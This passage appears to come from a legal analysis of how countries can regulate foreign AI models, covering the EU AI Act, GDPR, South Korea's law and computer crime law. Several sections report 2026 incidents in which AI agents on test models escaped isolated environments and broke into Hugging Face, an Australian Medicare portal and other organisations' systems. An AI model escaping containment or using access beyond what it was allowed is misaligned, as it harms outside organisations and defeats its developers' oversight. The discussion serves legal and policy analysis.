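The United States can also be the receiving country. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company whose Hailuo AI service generates images and short videos, in a federal court in California. The studios objected that Hailuo would generate images of Darth Vader or the Minions for any user who asked.

To establish jurisdiction in the United States, Disney's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) listed MiniMax's links to the country. Americans could get Hailuo from the Apple and Google app stores, use it in English and pay in dollars. Stripe, a Californian company, processed the payments, and Cloudflare, also Californian, allegedly kept copies of the videos on American servers. The terms of service named the US federal courts as one of two places to bring a lawsuit.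 MiniMax had also advertised to Americans and applied for American trademarks.

In May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he considered the defendants' contacts with the United States as a whole and found the application to register "MINIMAX" enough for an initial showing of jurisdiction. The ruling is provisional. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the record "contains competing evidence", which he had to resolve in the studios' favour at this stage.

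A trademark application is reasonable evidence of targeting, because the applicant declares that it intends to use the name in American commerce. But it would be strange to rely on it heavily, since a provider could serve the same customers without applying. The dollar subscriptions and the advertising seem to be stronger evidence.

The links through Stripe and Cloudflare deserve less weight. AI companies worldwide buy such services from American firms, so an American court that relied on such links could claim jurisdiction over almost any provider. Brazilian courts could not do the same, because few foreign providers depend on Brazilian suppliers.

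### An API open to the whole world

Suppose an American provider lets developers anywhere sign up for its API in English and bills them all in dollars. Under Pammer, this is little evidence that the provider aims its service at Brazil, because English and dollars are its usual language and currency. The model's good Portuguese is also weak evidence, because a model learns languages from its training text whether or not the provider wants customers who speak them.

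Other facts will often settle the matter. If the provider publishes a list of countries where it accepts customers and Brazil is on it, the provider plainly intends to do business with Brazilians. Brazilian tax on the invoices, a Brazilian bank in the advertising or a sales team in São Paulo would also be evidence of that intent. On Briskin's reasoning, it may be enough that the provider sees Brazilian billing addresses and keeps accepting payment, in which case arguing that it sells to everyone is a weak defence.

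The French developer's app for patients is a harder case. The developer targets Brazil if it offers the app there in Portuguese, but the provider receives the questions from the developer's server in France and may not know where the patients are. In Pammer, the firm that advertised the voyage acted on the shipping company's behalf, and the CJEU told the national court to check whether the shipping company knew, or should have known, about that firm's international business. The French developer does not act for the provider, because it buys a service and builds its own product.

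Shopify also operated unseen behind another firm's website, but its software ran on Briskin's phone and detected the phone's location. An API provider that receives only text has a better argument than Shopify had. That argument weakens if the provider promotes the app in its own directory, or receives patients' locations so that the model can suggest a nearby pharmacy.

The GDPR makes it harder for a supplier to stay outside the law. The processing only has to "relate to" the offering of a service, and under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a company that handles data on a customer's behalf can be covered because of the customer's targeting. If a developer in Texas aims an app at patients in Lyon, the provider in Virginia can have duties under the GDPR even if it never chose to serve France. Brazil's privacy law goes further by covering the processing of data about people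 located in Brazil, so the Brazilian authority would not have to prove targeting.

### Using privacy law for model safety

Almost any chatbot service processes personal data, if only because users have accounts and write about themselves. Privacy law is therefore a tempting way to regulate models from abroad, and several of its duties resemble safety duties. Under the GDPR, a company must keep personal data secure, assess high-risk processing before it starts, and normally report data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. Personal data must also be accurate, which matters when a model invents crimes, as ChatGPT did when it falsely said a Norwegian man had murdered two of his sons.

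However, these duties concern dangers that come from the use of personal data, and a model that explains how to make a nerve agent may reveal nothing about anyone. The GDPR's risk assessments cover risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include the right to life, but only when those risks result from processing personal data. The model's knowledge of nerve agents comes from chemistry texts, so the danger would remain even if the developer removed every name from the training data.

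Security of the weights is a more promising use, because theft is a danger under both privacy and safety law. This use depends on whether the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's privacy authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store any. Later that year the European Data Protection Board said that regulators must decide case by case, since it is sometimes possible to extract personal data from a model. If the weights do contain personal data, the GDPR could require a provider in Virginia to protect them. But the required protection would depend largely on the risk to the people the data describes. The GDPR might therefore require only modest security for a model that had memorised a few telephone numbers, even if a thief could use the model to attack a power grid.

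Privacy regulators could also use their power to stop a service to bargain for safety measures that the GDPR does not strictly require. A provider that is losing customers every day might agree. If the provider went to court instead, the regulator would have to justify each demand as data protection, and a demand for biological weapons tests would probably fail.

A better approach would be to copy the GDPR's territorial test into a safety law without its reference to personal data. Brazil could require certain tests of any provider that offers a frontier model to people in Brazil. A provider decides where to offer a model before launching it, so it would know in time which tests to run. Such a law could also require incident reports and limit the answers the model gives to Brazilians. It would not cover a provider that trained a dangerous model but did not offer it to anyone in Brazil, even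 if the provider guarded the weights poorly.

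## Offering a model on a market through an API

The EU's AI Act already applies a territorial test of this kind, taken from product regulation, to frontier models. EU toy safety rules apply once somebody offers toys for sale in the EU, wherever the factory is. They do not cover a factory in Shenzhen that makes toys for Brazil. The legal basis is territorial because the sale takes place in the EU, and a seller who dislikes the rules can sell elsewhere.

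When a customer in Lyon uses a model hosted in Virginia through an API, the weights stay in Virginia and the customer receives only text. Because the model doesn't physically cross the border, as an imported toy does, it is harder to tell when it has entered the European market. The EU's legislators therefore had to decide what counts as entry for such a model.

### The scope clause of the AI Act

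Article 2(1) lists whom the AI Act covers. Three of its points matter most for foreign models, in the wording that ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces:

- Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or elsewhere.
- Point (b) covers deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority.
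- Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Placing a model on the EU market means making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in that market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 97*) lists APIs as one way to place a model on the market, alongside downloads and physical copies. A Californian provider places its model on the EU market the first time it lets a customer in Lyon query it through an API.

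The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add examples such as a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and an app in an app store. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their reading of APIs seems likely to stand, because without it a provider could serve the whole EU and avoid the model rules by never handing over the weights.

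A provider places each model on the market only once, so the compliance deadline depends on what counts as a new model. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission accepts that a version released today may still benefit from the 2027 deadline if it comes from an older training run.

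### Output that reaches Europe

Point (c) covers cases that the market test would miss. Recital 22 of the EU AI Act gives the example of an EU company that hires a contractor abroad. The contractor runs data from the EU through an AI system in its own country and sends back the results. Nobody has sold or used the system in the EU, but its decisions may affect people there.

The rule on output in point (c) covers AI systems, not general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds something like a user interface. If a consultancy in Boston builds a tool on a frontier model to rank job applicants for a hospital in Lyon, point (c) covers the consultancy because the hospital uses the ranking. It does not impose the model duties on the company that developed the model, which arise only if the model is on the EU market. A frontier provider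 that offers its own chatbot is also the provider of a system, so point (c) can apply to it in that role.

This limit makes sense because text spreads so easily that some output of almost every model ends up in Europe. A rule based on output would therefore give the EU jurisdiction over nearly all model developers. Such a rule has milder consequences for AI systems, 85% of which would face no requirements, according to the Commission's estimate when it proposed the Act.

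Article 2(1)(c) applies where someone in the EU uses the output, while the related Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used" there. Suppose the consultancy ranks applicants for a hospital in Boston, and one of them forwards her ranking to the hospital in Lyon, which relies on it. The consultancy falls under the article's wording but not the recital's. The recital also does not specify whether the intention that counts is the consultancy's or that of the company that built the tool.

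A court could use the recital to read the article narrowly, which would be fairer to a company that did not know its output would reach Europe. But the article contains no condition about intention. Until the Court of Justice decides the question, a cautious company has to assume that actual use is enough for the article to apply.

### Duties at the systemic-risk level

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market has duties such as keeping technical documentation, publishing a summary of the training content and having a copyright policy. The safety duties apply to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

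| Kind of duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Release | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level |
| Development | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, misuse and malfunction |
| Disclosure | Notify the Commission of the model, give the AI Office technical documentation on request, and report serious incidents |

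Some of these duties start before training ends. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission expects providers to estimate the computation before they begin the large pre-training run. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations spread evenly over 100 days passes the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold after one day, so the Commission could hear about a Californian model nearly three months before the provider finishes training it.

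The provider must then assess the risks continuously, from the start of pre-training until the model is no longer in use. But the AI Act excludes development work before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that never leave the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover some of them.

### Developers in France and Texas

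In the running example, the American provider sells API access to a French developer, whose app advises a patient in Brazil. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider placed its model on the EU market when it first supplied the model to a developer there. The provider must therefore meet the AI Act's requirements for models, while the French developer must meet only whatever requirements the Act sets for the app. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reaches the same conclusion about a company that puts its own brand on a chatbot built on someone else's model, even if it has modestly fine-tuned that model.

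The provider's duties apply even though the patients are in Brazil, because selling API access in France is enough to trigger them. But they do little for the Brazilian patients, because the provider has to assess systemic risks to the EU, and a single overdose in São Paulo is not one.

Now suppose the developer is in Texas and the American provider has no European customers. The developer buys API access there, builds the same app and offers it to patients in Lyon. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is, and normally treats the American company that sold the API access as the model's provider. The Commission's stated purpose is to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act.

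Under the guidelines, a provider that says nothing about Europe takes on the duties even if it has never heard of the app. This is stricter than Pammer, where it mattered what the shipping company knew about its partner's business. The provider could argue in court that it never placed its model on the market, because the AI Act defines that as supply on the EU market and it supplied the model only in Texas. That argument has some force, because the Act does not spell out this case and the Commission's solution rests mainly on the purpose of the rules.

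The provider can protect itself by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover apps that other companies intend to offer there. If the Texan developer launches its app in Lyon anyway, the Commission treats that developer as the provider of the model.

In 2024, Meta withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, but not from Europeans who used a product containing the models. This exclusion would probably fail the Commission's later test, because a US company could still build such a product and sell it in the EU.

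Shifting the duties to the Texan developer is partly fair, since the provider should not be responsible for a customer who broke the rules. But the developer cannot perform those duties, because it has no access to the weights, cannot inspect the training run and does not control security in Virginia. The rule therefore effectively bans using an excluded frontier model in a European app.

It also fits awkwardly with the AI Act's definition of a provider as a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Texan developer neither developed the model nor had it developed.

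The guidelines also do not specify how much a provider must do to exclude the EU. A contract term might be enough when the provider knows nothing about the app's users, but it should not be enough if the provider can see that the patients are in Lyon and keeps collecting the fees, because its conduct then contradicts the exclusion.

Brazil could adopt the same rules for its own market. The French developer's app would then bring the American model onto the Brazilian market, and the provider would owe Brazil's duties for model providers without having dealt with anyone in Brazil. If the provider had clearly excluded Brazil, those duties would fall on the French developer, which, like the Texan developer, would be unable to perform them.

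### Chinese models on other companies' servers

More European companies are using Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud to build Qwen models into its product-management software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 made such models more attractive. Ofonagoro's *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that EU agencies are also evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure.

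Many customers use a model through a hosting company, which copies the weights onto its servers and sells access through its own API. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva) describes how the American coding tool Cursor used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 through an American host, Fireworks AI. Cursor's users could not see which model was writing their code.

Suppose a Chinese company uploads a model to an American repository, a cloud company in Frankfurt hosts it, and the French developer builds its app on the Frankfurt company's API. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is the Chinese company rather than the repository, and uploading the model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The Frankfurt company only passes on a model that is already on the market, and the French developer is responsible only for its app.

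The Chinese company therefore owes the safety duties, and would owe them even if the host were American. It knows how it trained the model, but it may have no staff or money in Europe. The EU can reach the host much more easily, and the host can stop serving the model to its customers, but it owes none of the model duties.

Product law usually deals with foreign manufacturers by placing duties on importers. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act requires importers to check that the manufacturer has done the required assessment. Importers of models have no such duty, because the Act's rules for models bind only the provider. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) notes more broadly that the Act presumes a fairly simple chain from model to system to user, even though platforms that host many models have become influential intermediaries.

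The Chinese company may not have many obligations either. A provider does not have to keep technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if its model is below the systemic-risk threshold and has a genuinely free and open-source licence. Above the threshold, an open licence brings no exemption. DeepSeek-V3 is probably below the threshold. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token (a small piece of text), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold.

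CERRE expects computing power to become a worse measure of risk as developers get better at distillation and building small specialised models. The Commission can still designate a capable model that took little computing power to train, but it would then have to enforce the duties against a company in China.

A host could also modify the model, and the guidelines would then treat it as a new provider if the change is significant. The suggested rough threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that means more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

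A host could therefore remove a model's safeguards without taking on any of a model provider's duties under the Commission's rough numerical measure. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing the safeguards might well do so. But a host that relied on the published number could reasonably object if the Commission fined it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that smaller modifications comply.

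The guidelines also leave a gap when the Chinese company clearly excludes the EU in its licence. They shift the duties to a company that builds the model into a European app, but do not cover a host that offers the model on its own through an API. The host has put the model on the EU market but did not develop it, so it does not fit the definition of a provider.

The EU could fix much of this by giving hosts an importer's duties. Before offering a systemic-risk model in the EU, a host would have to check that the developer had notified the Commission and appointed a representative. If the developer had not, the host could decline to offer the model or take over those duties itself. Unlike the Texan developer, a host has the weights, so it can test the model, add filters and protect its own copy, but it still could not explain how the Chinese company trained the model.

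### Whether market rules govern foreign conduct

The AI Act's duties apply when a model is supplied in the EU, but a Californian provider performs most of them in California, and the Commission asks about that work too. Mätzler reports that when the AI Office sent its first information requests in August 2026, it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their safety duties. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices.

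A provider could object that this in effect regulates conduct abroad. Toy rules cover the toy that a child in Lyon plays with, whereas the security measures protecting a model's weights in Virginia are not part of the answer that a patient in Lyon receives. A thief who stole the weights could use them to attack a French hospital even if the provider had never sold anything in France, so the sale has little to do with the danger. A provider's freedom to stay out of a market is also worth less when that market has 450 million people. Criddle's objection to rules imposed from abroad applies here too.

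The main reply is that countries have long regulated how goods sold in their markets are made abroad. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories in India, and the United States can refuse medicines from a factory whose owners do not let inspectors in. Inspections are needed because patients cannot see whether a pill is contaminated and border officials cannot test every pill. Frontier models raise the same problem, since a user in Lyon cannot tell from an ordinary answer whether the provider checked that the model would refuse to help with a biological weapon.

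The Court of Justice accepted a strong version of this argument in 2011. American airlines had challenged an EU scheme that made them surrender emission allowances for whole flights to and from Europe, including the parts over the Atlantic and the United States. The court held that the EU may allow airlines to operate at its airports only if they meet its conditions, even though some of the pollution originates outside the EU. Within two years, after protests from the United States, China and other countries, the EU suspended the scheme for most intercontinental flights.

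The reply is convincing for evaluations and mitigations, because these determine what the European customer gets. It is weaker for security. Customers have some interest in the provider's security, because an intruder who altered the weights in Virginia could change the answers they get in Lyon. Theft is the bigger danger, though, and it threatens Europeans whether or not the provider sells to them. The EU has a valid basis for a security duty, since the provider chose to do business there, but the duty is only loosely connected to that business. It probably causes little friction in practice, because the United States also wants American companies to protect their weights from theft.

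Disclosure duties are easier to defend. A regulator cannot judge a model on its market without knowing how the developer tested it, and answering the regulator's questions does not force the developer to train the model differently.

The market-entry argument is as strong legally for Brazil or Iceland as for the EU, although a provider would lose far less by leaving Iceland.

### South Korea's broader clause

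South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains. The Act adopts the effects principle without the usual requirement that the effect be substantial.

The EU and Korean laws would often cover the same companies, since a provider that sells a model in Seoul affects users there. They could differ when a provider's terms exclude the country. If the Texan developer offered its app in Seoul against the American provider's terms, the EU's approach would shift the model duties to the developer. The Korean clause could still cover the provider, because its model would still affect Korean users.

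Read literally, the clause also covers an American company that uses AI to price goods it exports to Korea, even though no Korean uses the system. Korean regulators will probably have to read it more narrowly. Eichen notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the text gives little detail about whom its obligations cover.

The Korean safety duties are also narrower because they begin at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A company offering a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore has safety duties in the EU but not in Korea. Above the Korean threshold, a company may have to plan for risks over the system's whole life, take measures to protect users and report the results to the science ministry.

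Foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there if they are large enough. According to Chambers, the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own, and the ministry can order a company to stop a violation. This helps Korea enforce its broad claim of jurisdiction, although the representative does not have the model's weights.

The U.S. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* treats the law mainly as a condition of doing business in Korea and advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch a product there. A provider that follows this advice will prepare for Korea much as it does for the EU, even though the Korean clause could also apply to companies that never launch there.

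## Models tested or used only inside the company

Market-based laws like the AI Act normally start to apply when a provider offers a model to customers. But providers also test models they don't offer to anyone, write code with them and use them to develop the next ones. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

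The home country can regulate a model's internal use. California's SB 53, for example, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Brazil and France have a weaker claim to regulate a model that stays in California, because it has no users in either country. Jurisdiction over internal use became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were running internally got into other organisations' computers.

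### The 2026 incidents

In July, AI agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later, according to The Next Web's *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" played the largest confirmed part.

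OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. American authorities responded first. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) led fifteen states in telling OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could run them responsibly. California sued OpenAI in November. The European Commission also took up the case because the incident had affected customers in the EU.

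Anthropic, also in San Francisco, then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission asked whether the breaches at either company had affected any EU-based organisations. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents.

The third incident was the earliest. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

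The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. The prime minister's department reviewed the incident with Australia's cybersecurity agencies and AI Safety Institute. Australia now plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

The Medicare breach is the clearest example of the gap in market-based rules. OpenAI has customers in Australia, but they had nothing to do with the breach and could not buy the agent involved. A rule that applied only to models offered to Australians would not have covered the breach.

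### How the AI Act might cover internal use

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's application to internal use an open question. It finds four possible routes in Article 2(1):

| Wording in the Act | How internal use might fit |
|---|---|
| Putting an AI system into service | The provider supplies the system for its own use in the EU |
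| Placing an AI system on the market | The provider makes the system available in the EU for business use, including in its own business |
| Deployers located in the EU | The provider's staff in the EU use the system |
| Output used in the EU | The system runs abroad, but staff in the EU use what it produces |

Suppose an American provider lets engineers in its Dublin office write code with an unreleased model that runs in Virginia. The first route fits well because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The third and fourth routes also fit because the engineers work in Dublin and use the model's code there.

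But all four routes depend on something happening in the EU. If the provider restricts the model to staff in California, it is not clear that any of them applies, although the model is no less dangerous to Europeans. If none does, a company could easily avoid the rules by keeping the engineers who use the model outside the EU.

The four routes also concern AI systems, but the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to providers of general-purpose models. For models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research argues that staff usually work with a model as part of a system, and that under Recital 97 a provider that builds its own model into such a system has placed the model on the market.

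Recital 97 supports both sides. It says the model duties should not apply to models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That favours Apollo Research's reading for frontier models, although it appears only in a recital.

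Another argument is based on the systemic-risk models that the provider already sells in the EU, since its duty to manage their risks also covers their development. Several providers have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Pistillo treats this as a separate question from internal deployment, because these duties apply only if the Act already covers the model.

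The duties that apply throughout a model's life may still matter more for OpenAI and Anthropic than any of the four routes, since both companies sell models in Europe. If an internal research model came from the same large pre-training run as a model sold in the EU, the Commission would treat the two as one model, so the provider would arguably have to manage the internal version's risks too. This argument would not cover a model from a new pre-training run, at least until the provider released it.

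### The exemption for research and testing

The main obstacle to all these arguments is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing or development activity on a system or model from the AI Act until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research accepts that this excludes training and other work before any deployment. Its four routes are therefore most useful for a model that staff already use in their jobs, and much less useful for one still under test, as OpenAI's models were when they reached Hugging Face.

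A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Under Apollo Research's narrow reading, a model built to study how neural networks work might qualify, but one that helps engineers improve the next product would not. The label "research model" would therefore not be enough to exempt the model in the Hugging Face incident.

The testing exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an escape, though one could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the model reaches somebody else's servers. The Medicare agent is a closer fit, because its task apparently involved live websites from the start, but the Act would still apply only if that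 task had some connection to the EU.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, quotes him as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

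The comparison is a good argument that international law allows the EU to regulate such escapes, because the effects principle can cover harm in Europe from a laboratory in California. But it does not show that the EU has done so, since Article 2 of the AI Act contains no general effects rule like South Korea's.

The rule on output comes closest to applying, because the output of an agent that attacks a German server has an effect in Germany. But the rule applies only if somebody uses the output in the EU, and it would be odd to say that the victim of a break-in uses it. Scannell therefore seems right about the escape itself. His argument is weaker if the Commission asks instead whether a provider with models on the EU market managed their risks properly during development.

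The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the two companies' testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty, and that the EU would need to update the Act if the exemption really is that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objects to any reading that leaves a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

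Lagodinsky's proposal to clarify the law seems better than stretching its current wording. A company needs to know which rules apply before it decides how to isolate a test, and it cannot know that if the answer depends on where an agent might go after escaping.

### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer incidents and worked with the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. These requests covered the incidents in more detail than the general ones the AI Office had sent to more than 30 companies in August.

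Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the AI Office's requests in two speeches in October without naming the companies. She said the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns the provider's test facilities, which may be entirely in the United States.

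Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its sources said the proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, and that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

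As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a decision to open proceedings. Opening them would probably force the Commission to explain how it reads Article 2(8), though it would not establish a breach. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on poor risk assessment instead of the escape, but that case would depend on which models the companies had already placed on the EU market. A laboratory with no European customers could therefore have the same accident without facing such a case.

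### Computer crime law

Breaking into a computer is already a crime in nearly every country, whether or not the country has an AI law. Countries usually apply this law whenever the affected computer is on their territory. The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members include the United States, Australia and most EU countries, requires them to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right". According to its official commentary, a country's territorial jurisdiction includes attacks from abroad on computers inside its borders.

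An American court reached the same result in the case of Aleksey Ivanov, whom prosecutors accused of breaking into a Connecticut company's computers from Russia. In 2001 the judge held that American law applied because the computers were in Connecticut and the harm occurred there. The FBI could arrest Ivanov only because it had lured him to Seattle with a fake job interview.

On this basis, Australia has a straightforward claim over the Medicare breach. Germany has the same kind of claim over an OpenAI agent's intrusion into DseWiki, a German website, if the site's servers are in Germany. Neither country has to prove that the provider sold anything to its residents or aimed a service at them.

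The harder problem is intent, because Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires the accused to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI has said the Medicare incident was unintentional. The person who asked for research on medical spending probably did not expect a break-in, and a court cannot convict the agent. Australian law can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove such a culture from a single accident.

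A private lawsuit in California raises the same difficulty. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's computer crime statute, which also allows civil claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a new California law that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

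The new California law prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but the computer crime statute still requires proof that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to The Next Web. A company that repeated the same kind of test after dozens of such failures may find it harder to claim that it did not know what might happen.

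Australia may change its criminal law to deal with this. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review. They include developing options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company shows it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

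An AI version of this offence could remove the need to prove that anyone at the company meant to break in. It would work much like a development duty, because the company would defend itself by showing how it isolated and monitored its tests. Australia would struggle to justify inspecting a laboratory in San Francisco on the basis of risk alone, but it has a much better claim to ask about the laboratory's precautions after an agent from the laboratory has entered an Australian government computer.

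### What criminal law cannot prevent

Criminal law can punish unauthorised access, data theft and damage, which may make companies more careful. But it gives Australia no power to inspect a foreign test before it starts or to stop one that looks dangerous. Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing the intrusion. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public.

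The review also recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email but still 57 days after the breach. Such a duty is easy to justify when the affected computer is in Australia, but it cannot make up for a company's failure to monitor its own tests.

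Some incidents are warning signs even though they don't affect another country. In one of the incidents in California's complaint, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. The affected computers belonged to OpenAI, so foreign computer crime laws offered little basis for action. Yet other governments could have learned a good deal from the incident about how well the company controlled its models.

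California can do more because OpenAI is there. Its lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. He is relying on general state laws, perhaps because SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

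The complaint also cites the intrusions at the German site and on Australian government websites. If California wins, a court order could therefore protect Germans and Australians better than a prosecution in either country, but their governments cannot decide what California asks for or whether it settles.

A receiving country could gain more influence over internal models by attaching conditions to the models that a company sells there. The EU could require any company that offers a frontier model on its market to contain and monitor all its frontier models, including those used only by its own staff. This requirement would have covered OpenAI's test models whether or not an escape counts as placing a model on the market. The ruling on airline emissions offers some support for this approach, but the connection to the EU would be weaker here because customers in the EU never use the internal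 models.

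## Orders for one country and orders for the whole world

A country with legal authority over a foreign provider still has to decide how far its orders should reach. Suppose a Brazilian judge finds that an American model gives patients dangerous advice about a medicine. The judge could order the provider to stop giving that advice to people in Brazil, or to stop giving it to anyone.

A court with power over a company can sometimes tell it what to do abroad. English judges, for example, have frozen defendants' bank accounts worldwide since the late 1980s. But power over the company is not enough to justify a worldwide order. Canada's highest court also required that the wider order be necessary to make the injunction effective, according to Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect was only to way to protect against irreparable harm*.

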